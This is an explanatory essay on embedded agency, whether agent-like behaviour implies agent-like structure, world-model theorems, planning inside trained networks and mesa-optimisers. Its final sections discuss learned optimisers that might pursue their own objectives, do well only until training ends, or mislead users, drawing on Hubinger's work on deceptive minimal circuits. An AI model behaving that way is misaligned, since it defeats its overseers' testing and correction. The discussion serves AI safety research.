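A program can also use its own text to simulate itself, and Zhang and colleagues construct one that does so inside a virtual machine. But it cannot simulate itself both completely and in real time. Suppose each simulated step takes ten real steps. After 1,000 real steps, the simulated program has completed 100 steps, the copy it is simulating has completed ten, and the copy inside that has completed one. There are only three copies at that point, and more appear only as the program keeps running. But the first copy is 900 steps behind, so the program can't use it to predict its own next step. A faster computer wouldn't help, because it would speed up the program and its copies equally.

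If the robot waited to see what its simulated self did before moving, the simulated self would also wait for its own simulation, and this regress would keep the robot from ever moving. The quine can print its own description without this problem because it finishes without waiting for the copy to run.

Part of a robot's memory also cannot track everything that is happening in the robot, because it would need a different setting for each state the whole memory could be in. Three bits can be in eight states, but two of those bits have only four settings, so at least one setting would have to represent more than one state of the whole. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses similar reasoning to argue that a computer inside our universe could simulate a universe but could not exactly simulate ours, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it.

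An agent can therefore have a complete description of itself without knowing what it will do. Demski and Garrabrant call this logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes. They point out that an agent smaller than its world might know the true laws of physics and the initial conditions but can only roughly work out the consequences.

This matters for AI systems that try to improve themselves. Zhang and colleagues prove that no procedure can decide in every case whether a change to a program would improve it. They also argue that complete self-improvement without outside help may require a system to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They see only partial signs of this ability in current language models, which they think lack full access to descriptions of themselves. But situational awareness requires much less, since people can know their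 jobs, employers and weaknesses without a description of their neurons.

### How embedded agency treats self-reference

Even a correct self-description can cause trouble when an agent uses it to make decisions. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of someone mapping the final route of an unfinished road whose builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else. No map can be accurate, because the road depends on the map. A similar problem arises in rock-paper-scissors if each player can predict the other and wants to win. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing a move, neither ever finishes.

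Game theory avoids the contradiction by having each player choose each move with probability 1/3. Reflective oracles extend this solution. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can, such as whether a given program will ever stop. An oracle usually can't answer every such question about programs that consult it. Answering them all takes a stronger oracle, which has the same limitation, and so on without end. A reflective oracle avoids this hierarchy because it can answer questions about programs that consult it, giving a random answer when any definite one would be wrong. However, agents in this theory need unlimited computing power.

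Another puzzle concerns an agent that knows its own program and can take either $5 or $10. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 would get it more than taking the $10. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the $5. If the agent proved the claim "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The second half of the claim would then be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of the claim would make it true. By Löb's theorem, an agent that can prove this can also prove the claim itself, and it then takes the $5.

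The robot's loop couldn't make this mistake because it doesn't reason about itself. It would compare 5 with 10 and take the $10. An agent can choose worse because its selector has more information about the agent, which is a further reason not to assume selectors must be self-aware.

### The decider in the self-model

Many people feel that a self-aware inner self somewhere in their head considers the options and decides. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *The Active Self* that this inner self is a concept in the brain's self-model and doesn't correspond to any part of the brain. In his view, the concept has no more of a role in the brain's basic workings than the concept of a lithium-ion battery does. He called it the homunculus until January 2026, when he renamed it the Active Self, partly because Dennett's homunculus was mostly passive.

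Byrnes starts from the idea that the brain learns to predict what will happen next. It can soon predict a rock in the hand almost perfectly, and it can ignore the random specks on an untuned television. But a live mouse keeps doing things that are both surprising and important, and the brain comes to treat this unpredictability as a property of the mouse. When a person reaches for a coffee and drinks it, the brain can predict the result but not the exact movements. In such cases, it models the person as wanting that result.

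A small child's brain can then apply the same model to its own activity. An appealing idea comes up, the brain starts planning how to achieve it, the plans are hard to predict, and the result often follows. The brain explains this by representing something inside itself, the Active Self, that wants the result. In this self-model, nothing else causes the Active Self to want what it wants, so the model has no second decider behind it. A regress arises only if a theorist treats the Active Self as a real mechanism and asks what inside it decides.

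In *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions*, Byrnes explains how a brain could make choices without such a decider. Learned associations bring thoughts to mind, and each thought is motivating or demotivating to some degree. The brain keeps the motivating ones and discards the others. For example, the idea of driving to the beach may appeal to someone until it brings up the thought of sitting in traffic, so they stay at home.

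The same process can explain a person who says, "I want to get up, but I can't." The thought of being out of bed and the feel of the pillow are both motivating, and both motivations come from the same brain. But the self-model attributes the thought of getting up to the Active Self, because it is a thought about oneself, and treats the pillow's attraction as an outside force.

Byrnes supports his view with reports from people whose self-models are unusual. Some experienced meditators say they no longer have any sense of making decisions, yet many of them still write books or pursue academic careers. This suggests that a person can make complicated choices without representing an inner decider. But the evidence is self-reported, and a real decider might keep working after the feeling of one has gone. Byrnes's account of what happens instead is still a hypothesis, and some of the learned processes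 that assign motivation might be complex enough to count as agents.

A self-model can still affect what a system does. Byrnes accepts that it influences motivation by changing which thoughts bring up which others. Suppose the robot writes "I chose the lift" in a log after its loop has returned a plan. Deleting the entry would not change the choice. But if the selector uses the battery figure in the robot's self-model to score the routes, deleting that figure might change the route the robot takes, even though the self-model does not select the route.

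### What changes if awareness comes in degrees?

All of this treats self-awareness as something a part either has or lacks. Those who think it comes in degrees, as Levin thinks agency does, would object that a minimum of 2²⁰ bits is arbitrary and that the lowest parts might be very slightly self-aware.

The objection is right about the minimum. A thermostat that records whether its own heater is on could count as having a one-bit self-model. The limit on nesting depends on where we draw the line:

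| Minimum memory for a self-model | Most self-modelling systems that can be nested |
|---|---|
| 2³⁰ bits | 11 |
| 2²⁰ bits | 21 |
| 2¹⁰ bits | 31 |
| 1 bit | 41 |

As before, the robot has 2⁴⁰ bits, and each system has at most half the memory of the one around it. Even the most generous standard for self-awareness gives a limit of 41 nested systems, including the robot, because a self-model needs at least one bit. So treating self-awareness as a matter of degree doesn't bring back the regress, though a part that falls below a chosen minimum might still store a little information about itself. A logic gate stores nothing, so it has no self-model at all. A different measure of awareness, such as how flexibly a part responds to its surroundings, could give the gate a score above zero, but that score would not mean that the gate represented itself.

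## Does behaving like an agent require being built like one?

The regress argument is most plausible if "agent" describes behaviour in one premise and internal structure in another. A proof that whatever behaves like an agent also has an agent-like architecture, with a world model, a goal and a search process, would help to connect these two meanings.

In 2019, Scott Garrabrant, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. His longer version of the claim is that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be some agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention.

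Garrabrant said the question was not well specified, and he mostly doubted that anyone could define its terms so that the claim was true, useful and still in the spirit of the original. Defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce would make the claim true by definition. He also saw a possible conflict with Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can tell from a program's text whether its behaviour has some interesting property. He hoped to avoid this by making the claim about probabilities and taking the program's whole history into account.

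### Lookup tables and wasps

A giant lookup table is a list that gives an action for every possible sequence of observations. If the delivery robot's makers used its program to fill in such a table and then replaced the program with the table, the robot would behave exactly as before, but without a world model, a goal or a search. If the robot makes one of ten observations at each step, the table would need 10²⁰ entries for sequences of twenty observations alone.

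Garrabrant didn't count the table as a direct counterexample, because an agent-like architecture might be the only way to find the right entries. In this case, the robot's original program supplied them.

A short program could also print every possible table. With two observations, two actions and three steps, a table has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 rows, so there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 tables. The program can print them all, including the best one, without any information about the world. But using the best table requires picking it out from the other 16,383, and that may take an agent-like architecture. This is why Garrabrant's longer version includes the process that drew attention to the program.

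Even if the longer version were true, it would not support the regress argument, because the makers who filled in a table and the person who picked it from a list are not parts of the robot.

The Sphex wasp raises a similar question about evolution. As the story is usually told, the wasp drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check the burrow. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few centimetres away, she drags it back and checks again, and she may repeat this dozens of times. This is somewhat idealised, since some wasps stop checking after a few rounds. One commenter asked Garrabrant whether such a wasp is not an agent, or is part of a larger agent that includes her ancestors, whose lives and deaths did the searching. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution, but he suspected that evolution can't produce behaviour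 much more agent-like than the wasp's without producing an optimiser inside the animal.

A definition this general risks making the claim trivial. If a "world model" is anything that carries information about the world, and a "search" is any process that yields information about outcomes, then reliably getting a particular outcome will always involve both. Another commenter reached much the same conclusion by defining agent-like behaviour as behaviour that makes some outcome more likely than chance, where an observer could have specified the outcome in advance. This excludes a star, because "it shines" only describes what the star was going to do anyway. It includes a bacterium, which must somehow have and use information about its surroundings and the effects of its actions. But the commenter doubted that these ingredients had to be part of an "architecture" in the ordinary sense, meaning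 an obvious feature of the design.

The AI safety researcher Alex Flint illustrated the difference with a computer that sends out simple robots each day to collect some resource. Each evening it finds the robots that collected the most, and the next day it sends out more like them. This works like natural selection, and it is hard to identify a world model or a planner in it. In a second version, the computer uses video from the robots to train a program that predicts how well any design would do, then searches for the design with the best prediction. Here the predictor is clearly a world model and the search is planning. Both versions improve the robots, but the second should do so much faster. This suggests that an agent-like architecture may be an efficient way to get results, but not the only way.

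### Attempts to state a theorem

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, John Wentworth (2022) discussed a version of this question for which another researcher, Thomas Kwa, had offered a prize. Kwa's version, as Wentworth describes it, starts with a system that steers distant parts of the world into a small subset of their possible states. The aim is to show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. Wentworth added that the steering must be robust, meaning that it still works when circumstances change.

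Flint considered several counterexamples, including a virus that can leave a whole population coughing and a computer that can wait 24 hours and then use a hidden software flaw to take over thousands of other machines. Neither has a world model. The usual reply is that these systems don't steer robustly. People develop immunity and vaccines, and engineers repair the flaw, whereas an agent could look for another flaw. A second reply is that a computer is very unlikely to contain a working exploit unless someone programmed it, and the programmer has a world model. Flint answered that a programmer is an even less likely arrangement of atoms than the computer.

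Flint also raised a more general objection in the comments on *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*. Suppose an agent first learns a world model and then searches for a plan, doing both by gradient descent, which makes many small improvements. Flint claimed that another agent could mix the two processes, repeatedly adjusting its plan against temporary world models. It would eventually reach the same plan, but its memory would never contain a model representing everything it believes. Such an agent would generally need more computation, so Flint thought it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient agents keep modelling and planning separate. Without such a proof, good behaviour doesn't show that an agent has a separate planner, let alone that the planner is itself an agent.

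Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024) is the most detailed attempt to state the question mathematically. It divides an agent into three parts, none of which has to be an agent itself: a world model that predicts what will happen, a planning module that proposes actions, and a representation of the agent's values that determines which predicted outcome is best.

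Altair wants to start with a large collection of programs, run each in many environments, and keep only those that do well. The environments must be varied, because a simple trick may succeed in a narrow set. For example, a program that always follows the left-hand wall will get through any maze without loops. To exclude giant lookup tables, he also limits how long a program's description can be. But the limit can't be too strict, because no ten-line program will do well at a hard task.

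Suppose we could measure the degree of agent structure in a program π on a scale from 0, for a lookup table, to 1, for an ideal agent. The theorem Altair hopes for would then say roughly that

structure(π) ≥ *f*(*t*, ε, *L*)

where *t* is how long the program has run, ε is how far its performance falls short of the ideal, and *L* is the length of its description. Ideally *f* would approach 1 as *t* grows, ε shrinks, and *L* falls towards the length of the shortest real agent. We could then work out a minimum amount of agent structure without looking inside the program.

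Another way to exclude lookup tables is to test programs in new environments. If the office building gets a fourth route to the fifth floor, the robot's table will have no rows for it, but a robot with a planner could include it in its search.

Altair said this was not yet a theorem or even a conjecture, because he had not defined most of its terms. He also thought some programs might perform perfectly without any agent structure, and said proving this would be just as exciting. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". It adds that if the conjecture is false, there could be systems that do well in many environments and are less dangerous because they are not agents. LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem*, an index of posts last edited in March 2026, still presents the question as open.

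Even a successful theorem might not establish whether an agent contains another one. When a reader asked about agents hidden inside a program, Altair answered that any measure of agent structure should count such a program as having some, but that a hidden agent would go undetected if it had not yet affected performance. According to *Defining agents*, one of the group's research problems is finding a formal test for whether a system contains an agent, and where.

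### The good regulator theorem

An older result seems to prove part of what Garrabrant wanted. In 1970, the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, which people often summarise as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a system under control, as a thermostat controls a room's temperature.

The theorem shows much less than this summary suggests. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that, under several strong assumptions, it shows only that a regulator that makes its system as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy, one that always gives the same action in the same state. Conant and Ashby then interpreted this policy as a model of the system. But the policy might give the same action in every state. Suppose one button always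 brings a lift to the ground floor. A controller that only presses this button makes the lift's position perfectly predictable. It would work equally well in a building with three floors or thirty, so it is hard to see what its policy could be a model of.

Horibe and Suzuki (2025) mention another kind of counterexample in *Agency at the Interface*, the simple vehicles imagined by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. In one of them, each of two light sensors drives the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle swings left towards the lamp. It appears to want to reach the light, but Horibe and Suzuki attribute this appearance to the observer, not to any model in the vehicle. They add that more recent mathematical work lets an observer treat even these vehicles as having a model. However, that work starts from a successful regulator,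 so it doesn't explain how the regulator came about.

### What a general agent must know

Richens and colleagues proved a stronger result about agents that can pursue many different goals. They define a world model as a set of estimates of how likely the world is to move from one state to another after each action. This definition is narrower than common usage. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), people also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

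The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, at least two actions, and probabilities that don't change over time. Every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state of the world, and its choices involve no randomness. It receives a goal, which may be a sequence of subgoals or a choice between several sequences. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

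The agent must also be competent. For every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time, this one must succeed at least 72 per cent of the time. The theorem does not depend on how the agent works or how it learned.

The proof recovers the world model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching which alternative it pursues. Suppose we want to know how often the lift opens when the delivery robot calls it, and the true figure is 90 per cent. We tell the robot that it will call the lift ten times and can succeed in either of two ways:

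- It turns left first, and the lift then opens at most *r* times out of ten.
- It turns right first, and the lift then opens more than *r* times out of ten.

The robot can't influence how often the lift opens, so it does best to choose the more likely alternative. We repeat the question with different values of *r*.

| *r* | Chance of at most *r* | Chance of more than *r* | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
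| 7 | 0.07 | 0.93 | Right |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.74 | Right |
| 9 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |

An ideal robot switches from right to left when *r* reaches 9 only if the lift's chance of opening is between about 0.84 and 0.93, and this robot does so. With a hundred calls, the switch would come at 90, and the range would narrow to between about 0.894 and 0.904. We can therefore estimate the lift's chance of opening without looking inside the robot or calling the lift ourselves. The same method works for every other transition in the building.

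A less competent robot may switch too early or too late, so the estimate is less precise. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the lift, *P* is 0.9. If the robot manages half the best possible success rate on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most 0.06. If it manages half on goals up to depth 10,001, the error is at most 0.006. So an agent that often fails must still have learned a great deal if it can pursue very long sequences of subgoals.

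The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the lift jams once in a thousand calls, the first of these robots could be wrong by about 0.006, which is six times the true rate.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every level of training, their agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about it. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. As the agent learned to handle deeper goals, the error fell at about the rate in the formula.

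The theorem does not extend to agents that look only one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can recover any information about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is ideal at immediate goals but has no competence at longer ones. If the robot's goal is for the lift to be open at the next step, it only needs to know that calling the lift is more likely to work than anything else it could do. It would make the same choice whether calling works 90 per cent of the time or 60. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a simple selector, such as the robot's five-line loop, has a world model.

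### Does the theorem extend to more realistic agents?

Real agents often act at random and see only part of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For the theorem to apply to an agent that acts at random, the agent must achieve more than half of the best possible success rate. An agent that achieved only half could choose between the two alternatives by tossing a coin every time, and its choices would reveal nothing.

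Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose the robot can choose between having the lift open *r* times in a row and having it fail to open once. The chance of 21 openings in a row is 0.109, which is higher than the 0.1 chance of a single failure, but the chance of 22 is only 0.098. An ideal robot therefore switches to the single failure when *r* reaches 22, which implies that the lift's chance of opening is between about 0.897 and 0.901.

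Surprisingly, the result for partly hidden worlds holds even if the agent's sensors always give the same reading. The goals in the proof are about what really happens, so the agent can achieve them without noticing. After its first move, it can wander at random until it has happened to call the lift often enough. It reasons only to work out which alternative is more likely.

Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if the goals were about what the agent observes. With such goals, an agent whose readings were all the same could be ideal without knowing anything about the building. A penalty for taking too long might also break the proof, since wandering at random would no longer be the best strategy. This matters for the delivery robot, which loses a point every minute.

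### Why a world model is not an inner agent

The theorem is much weaker than Garrabrant's claim. Richens and colleagues say it shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. A giant lookup table with a row for every combination of goal and history could meet their conditions if its entries were good enough. Their method needs only the agent's choices, so it would extract the same probabilities from the table as from a robot with a planner making the same choices. The table would therefore contain a world model in their sense without doing any search.

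An agent could satisfy every condition of the theorem, and so must contain a world model, without having any part that is itself an agent. The recovered model is a list of probabilities, such as 0.9 for the lift opening after a call. Like a map of the building, it has no goal and does nothing by itself.

The theorem does add something to the intentional stance. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey certain rules of rationality, we can describe the agent as having beliefs and maximising expected utility. Richens and colleagues object that beliefs and a utility function may fit even an agent that acts entirely at random, so we can't infer from such a fit what the agent has learned. Their own method recovers facts about the world, which we can check against the world itself.

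An agent might need to know more than those facts. Suppose the lift and the lobby lights tend to fail together. The robot could pursue its goals perfectly in the present building without knowing whether one failure causes the other. It might need to know this if an electrician rewired the lights. Richens and Everitt had earlier shown that an agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. Kenton and colleagues' test is whether a system would adapt if its actions had different effects, so passing it seems to require more knowledge than competence at many goals does.

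### Plans inside trained networks

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out whether it uses a world model to plan. They usually begin by training a probe, a small program that tries to read some fact, such as the next move, from the network's internal activity. They then change that activity and check whether the network's behaviour changes to match. The second step is important because, as Richens and colleagues warn, the probe may have learned part of the fact during its own training instead of reading it all from the network.

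The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally combines a neural network with a separate search through possible moves. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network by itself. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could read the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Altering the network's activity on the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of next move. So the network takes future moves into account, though this doesn't show that it compares several complete plans.

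The puzzle game Sokoban gives more direct evidence. The player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a target. The player can't pull, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues examined a network that had learned the game by trial and error. Its designers had given it a memory and several rounds of computation before each move, but no planner and no model of the game.

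Bush and colleagues trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Together, these form a map of the network's plan. The plan grew over successive rounds of computation, much like a search that works both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the researchers wrote a different route into the network's activity, the network tended to follow it, even if it was longer. During training, these plans appeared at about the same time as the network began to benefit from extra computation.

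Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network, also in 2025. The network stores its plans in what they call path channels, each a grid of numbers for one direction. A high number at a square in the "right" channel means that the network will push a box on that square to the right. Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time. These weights encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a world model that the network uses.

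The network uses the same channels to select a route. If a path runs into a wall, the network puts negative numbers there, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps. Another route can then replace it. When several routes are possible, the strengths of the numbers determine which one remains. This resembles W-learning, Humphrys's method in which modules compete for control of a robot, except that a route in a path channel is only a row of numbers and has no goal of its own.

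The Sokoban network as a whole comes close to the structural definition of an agent, although nobody designed it to have a world model or a search. This is limited support for Garrabrant's idea, because researchers chose a network they already knew was good at a puzzle that rewards planning, and they have explained only part of how it works. Nothing they found in it is a subagent. The weights that extend a path predict the result of a move, and the competition between paths determines which one the network follows, but neither the weights nor the competition has both a goal and a model of the world.

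In agents built from large language models, part of the architecture can be outside the trained network. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which a language model writes out plans and requests for tools, and ordinary software carries them out. The software also stores the system's memory and controls which tools the model may use, when to try again and when to stop. A single line of code, such as a rule to stop after three failed attempts, can settle what the system does next. Changing the software can make the same language model reliable or surprisingly unstable. Researchers who looked for an agent-like architecture only inside the language model could therefore miss much of it.

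## Is a mesa-optimiser an agent inside another agent?

The Sokoban network had no built-in planner, but it learned to make plans during training. AI safety researchers call a learned system like this a mesa-optimiser. The name suggests a small optimiser hidden inside a larger one, so mesa-optimisers can look like real examples of the nesting that the regress argument predicts.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimiser". To train a neural network, programmers choose a standard of success, the base objective, and an algorithm that adjusts the numbers in the network to do better by that standard. This algorithm, usually gradient descent, is the base optimiser. It produces a learned model, which is often just a set of rules of thumb. But if the learned model searches through possible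 plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective stored inside it, it is a mesa-optimiser, and the stored objective is its mesa-objective.

The two objectives can differ because nobody chooses the mesa-objective directly. Suppose a system is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. During training, aiming for doors and aiming for red things lead to the same behaviour. In a new maze with blue doors and red furniture, a system that aims for red things would navigate competently to the furniture. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favours whatever spreads an organism's genes but produced people who care about food and company, some of whom choose not to have children. They don't expect the analogy to survive close scrutiny.

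### Why training might produce a search

Training might produce a search even though a stored answer is faster to use. One reason is that a search can take much less space. Suppose the delivery robot works on a floor with *n* rooms in a grid, each with up to four doors. It could store which door to take first for every pair of rooms, which needs 2 bits for each of *n*(*n* − 1) pairs. Or it could store a map, with 4 bits per room to show which walls have doors, and a general routine for finding routes that takes, say, 2,000 bits.

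| Rooms | Bits for every answer | Bits for map and search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 180 | 2,040 |
| 33 | 2,112 | 2,132 |
| 34 | 2,244 | 2,136 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 2,400 |

With 34 or more rooms, the search is shorter than the stored answers. If the robot served fifty floors of 100 rooms each and could read a map on the wall of every floor, the stored answers would take 990,000 bits and the search routine still only 2,000. Hubinger and colleagues expect this saving to push training towards search, because base optimisers tend to favour simple models. In their example, the training environment contains a single long maze, and the shortest program that gets through it may be one that can solve any maze.

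Search also helps when situations vary. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates that remain. The base optimiser has *P* bits to spend on *N* situations, each of which needs a different policy. It can spend them all on tuning a policy for each situation. Or it can spend *f*(*x*) of them on building a model that does *x* bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The optimisation that goes into each situation is then

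(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

Suppose *P* is 1,000, each bit of search takes ten bits to build, and the model has time for at most 20 bits of search.

| Situations (*N*) | No search (*x* = 0) | Full search (*x* = 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 180 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 10 | 28 |

With more than ten situations, the search does better, because the model can apply all of its search to the situation it faces, while the base optimiser has to divide its tuning among all of them. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions.

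Other pressures work against search. A few simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly. A penalty on computing time favours stored answers, since a search for a route may have to examine all 100 rooms, while a table needs one look-up. Designers can also restrict a system to narrow tasks, or build in a search by hand, which reduces the benefit of learning one in training.

### "Produced by" and "part of"

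Hubinger and colleagues warn that "mesa-optimiser" doesn't mean "subagent". One commenter on the paper was still puzzled, because an optimiser found by the base optimiser sounded like an emergent subagent. One of the paper's authors replied that the mesa-optimiser is the entire trained model, which is a product of gradient descent and not a component of it. The author added that "emergent subagent" makes people imagine part of a model turning into an agent, which seemed very unlikely because it was unclear why gradient descent would favour such a model. Another commenter saw no reason to call this unlikely, since agents might also emerge in parts of a system that develops in something like an evolutionary landscape.

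This exchange depends on the difference between one system producing another and one system containing another. The two relations are easy to confuse, but either can hold without the other.

| Inner or later system | Outer or earlier system | Produced by it? | Part of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | Gradient descent | Yes | No |
| Brain | Evolution | Yes | No |
| Selector | Delivery robot | No | Yes |
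| Model that a network learns and runs while in use | That network | Yes | Yes |

The regress argument requires every agent to have another agent as a proper part. A network trained by gradient descent does not support the argument, because the network can be a mesa-optimiser without containing an agent. A mesa-optimiser without a world model would not itself be an agent in the structural sense.

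Hubinger and colleagues describe one way that part of a network could still be an agent. A system that predicts people well may have to run a process similar to human judgement, including motives, and that process might be an agent within the network. But it would be there because the task is about people, not because the network needed an agent to choose between its own plans.

### When parts work against the whole

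Demski and Garrabrant place mesa-optimisers within the wider problem of subsystem alignment, which means making sure that an agent's parts don't work against each other. Some of the difficulty comes from dividing up tasks. In their example of building a house, the part that plans the stairs is too small to hold the goal of the whole house. They ask how the system could get this part to do its job rather than convince the rest of the system that it is doing it.

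They think this may be manageable when people design every part. At some point, though, an agent has divided a problem as far as it knows how and must try things out. Writing a program that searches for a good translation system is easier than writing the translation system itself, but a powerful search may find a mesa-optimiser. The mesa-optimiser will tend to have a different objective from the base optimiser, because repeating the same search would be pointless. For example, if the base optimiser's objective is to get pizza, the mesa-optimiser's may be to knead dough.

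If the delivery robot ran such a search itself and installed the result as its route planner, the planner would be both a product and a part of the robot. The danger would depend partly on how capable each part was. Generative adversarial networks show the problem on a small scale. One sub-network produces fake images, another classifies images as real or fake, and training can fail if either becomes too strong for the other to learn from. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts shouldn't rely on being able to outsmart them.

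Testing may not reveal the problem, because an inner optimiser that understood the selection process might do well on the base objective only until its training ended. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the limits of testing with programs that should only ever print 1. Some programs of length *L* print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be certain from testing alone that a program of this length will never print a 0, we would have to wait as long as the slowest of these takes to do so, and that time grows with *L* faster than any computable function.

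### Can the smallest circuit contain an inner optimiser?

A strict enough limit on size might rule out such an optimiser. In *Open question*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem can be a "daemon", an older word for an inner optimiser with its own aims. He suspected that it cannot. Suppose a circuit uses 1,000 gates to make predictions and 50 more to work out whether predicting well serves its aims. During testing, those 50 gates always return "yes". Someone could replace them with a fixed "yes" and get a smaller circuit that makes the same predictions, so the original was not the smallest.

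Christiano saw two obstacles to turning this into a proof. Nobody had defined "daemon" precisely, and the two groups of gates might be so scrambled together that no efficient procedure could separate them. A commenter pointed out that the smaller circuit only has to exist, even if no one can find it efficiently. But relying on this rules out the most natural kind of proof, which would show how to build the circuit.

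Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the answer is probably yes. His argument goes like this:

1. Take a set of tasks so varied that the smallest circuit for all of them has to learn. It reads some examples, searches for a model that fits them, and runs the model.
2. Suppose that on one of these tasks, the search finds a model that behaves well on the examples and badly elsewhere.
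3. Combine all the tasks into one. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same circuit, and it runs the bad model whenever that task comes up.

The circuit is as small as possible, but the model it finds may not be, because the quickest search may not find the quickest model.

One commenter observed that the formal proof never uses the idea of search and would work for any property in place of deception. The proof establishes that a set of tasks whose smallest circuit is bad can be turned into a single task whose smallest circuit is bad. The rest of the argument depends on whether the first two steps describe real tasks. Another commenter doubted the first step, since a circuit that already contained good rules for each task would not need gates to search for them. Hubinger replied with the task of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function. There are too many such functions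 to store the answers, and it is hard to see what would beat a procedure like gradient descent.

A simpler counterexample needs no learning. Suppose the task is to predict what a person will say after thinking for some number of minutes, up to ten. One circuit has ten one-minute simulators in a row, followed by a selector that returns the output of the right one. A smaller circuit omits the selector and always returns the output of the tenth. The smaller circuit passes every test if the simulated person resolves never to use the extra minutes to change an answer that might be part of a test. The person can still change answers to other questions. The smallest circuit would then contain an agent that could mislead its users.

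This seems to settle Christiano's question for tasks that involve predicting agents, at least if such a person would keep the resolution. It doesn't support the regress argument, which requires an agent in every selector, because the robot's comparator just applies two rules to each pair of digits and is too simple to contain an agent.

### Can a mesa-optimiser produce another?

The circuit in Hubinger's argument is produced by one search and carries out another. If the model the circuit finds also searches, then the original search, the circuit and the model are all optimisers, and the model runs inside the circuit. If the circuit and the model are both agents, one agent contains another that it produced. The definitions allow the inner agent to learn a further model of its own.

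Hubinger worries that precautions taken at one level may not carry over to the next. Trainers might favour small circuits because they expect them to be safe, but the circuit they get may search for its own models in some other way. He calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", and asks which training processes would produce models that use the same process themselves. One commenter suggested that if a safe search worked as well as an unsafe one, the people judging a model's forecasts could prefer those that came from a safe inner search, but was unsure whether this could work in practice.

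Computing time is one limit on the depth of the series. To test a candidate at one level, the system must run the whole search at the level below. If every search tests at least 1,000 candidates, two levels require a million tests and *d* levels require 1,000ᵈ. A training run of 10²⁴ operations could contain at most eight levels, including the base optimiser, even if each of the innermost tests took a single operation.

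The series would probably end sooner because the problems get easier. Demski and Garrabrant expected a new objective because the inner optimiser must reduce the problem in some way, much as each of Attneave's homunculi has fewer jobs than the one around it. The robot's search might divide a floor of 100 rooms into blocks of ten and leave the route through each block to a separate routine. For ten rooms, a table of answers takes 180 bits and a search takes 2,040, so a base optimiser that favours short programs would use the table.

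### Mesa-search and mesa-control

Demski applied his distinction between selection and control to learned systems. A mesa-searcher fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser because it compares possible plans or outputs internally. A mesa-controller steers towards a result without making such comparisons. For example, a guided missile may track its target with a simple world model and calculate its course from a formula. *Selection vs Control* says that such a missile would lack a goal in the mesa-optimiser sense, even though its world model represents an objective. Limits on computing time might discourage a learned search, but Demski pointed out that they could fail to discourage a controller like this, because it needs so little computation.

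Demski thought one finding weakened the argument that a mesa-controller is less dangerous than a mesa-searcher because it doesn't plan strategically. Researchers had trained networks by reinforcement learning on many small problems, then frozen their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The networks still got better at each new problem as they worked on it. This suggested that they had learned a learning algorithm, running in their changing internal activity, and such an algorithm might adapt to new situations in ways its trainers hadn't foreseen.

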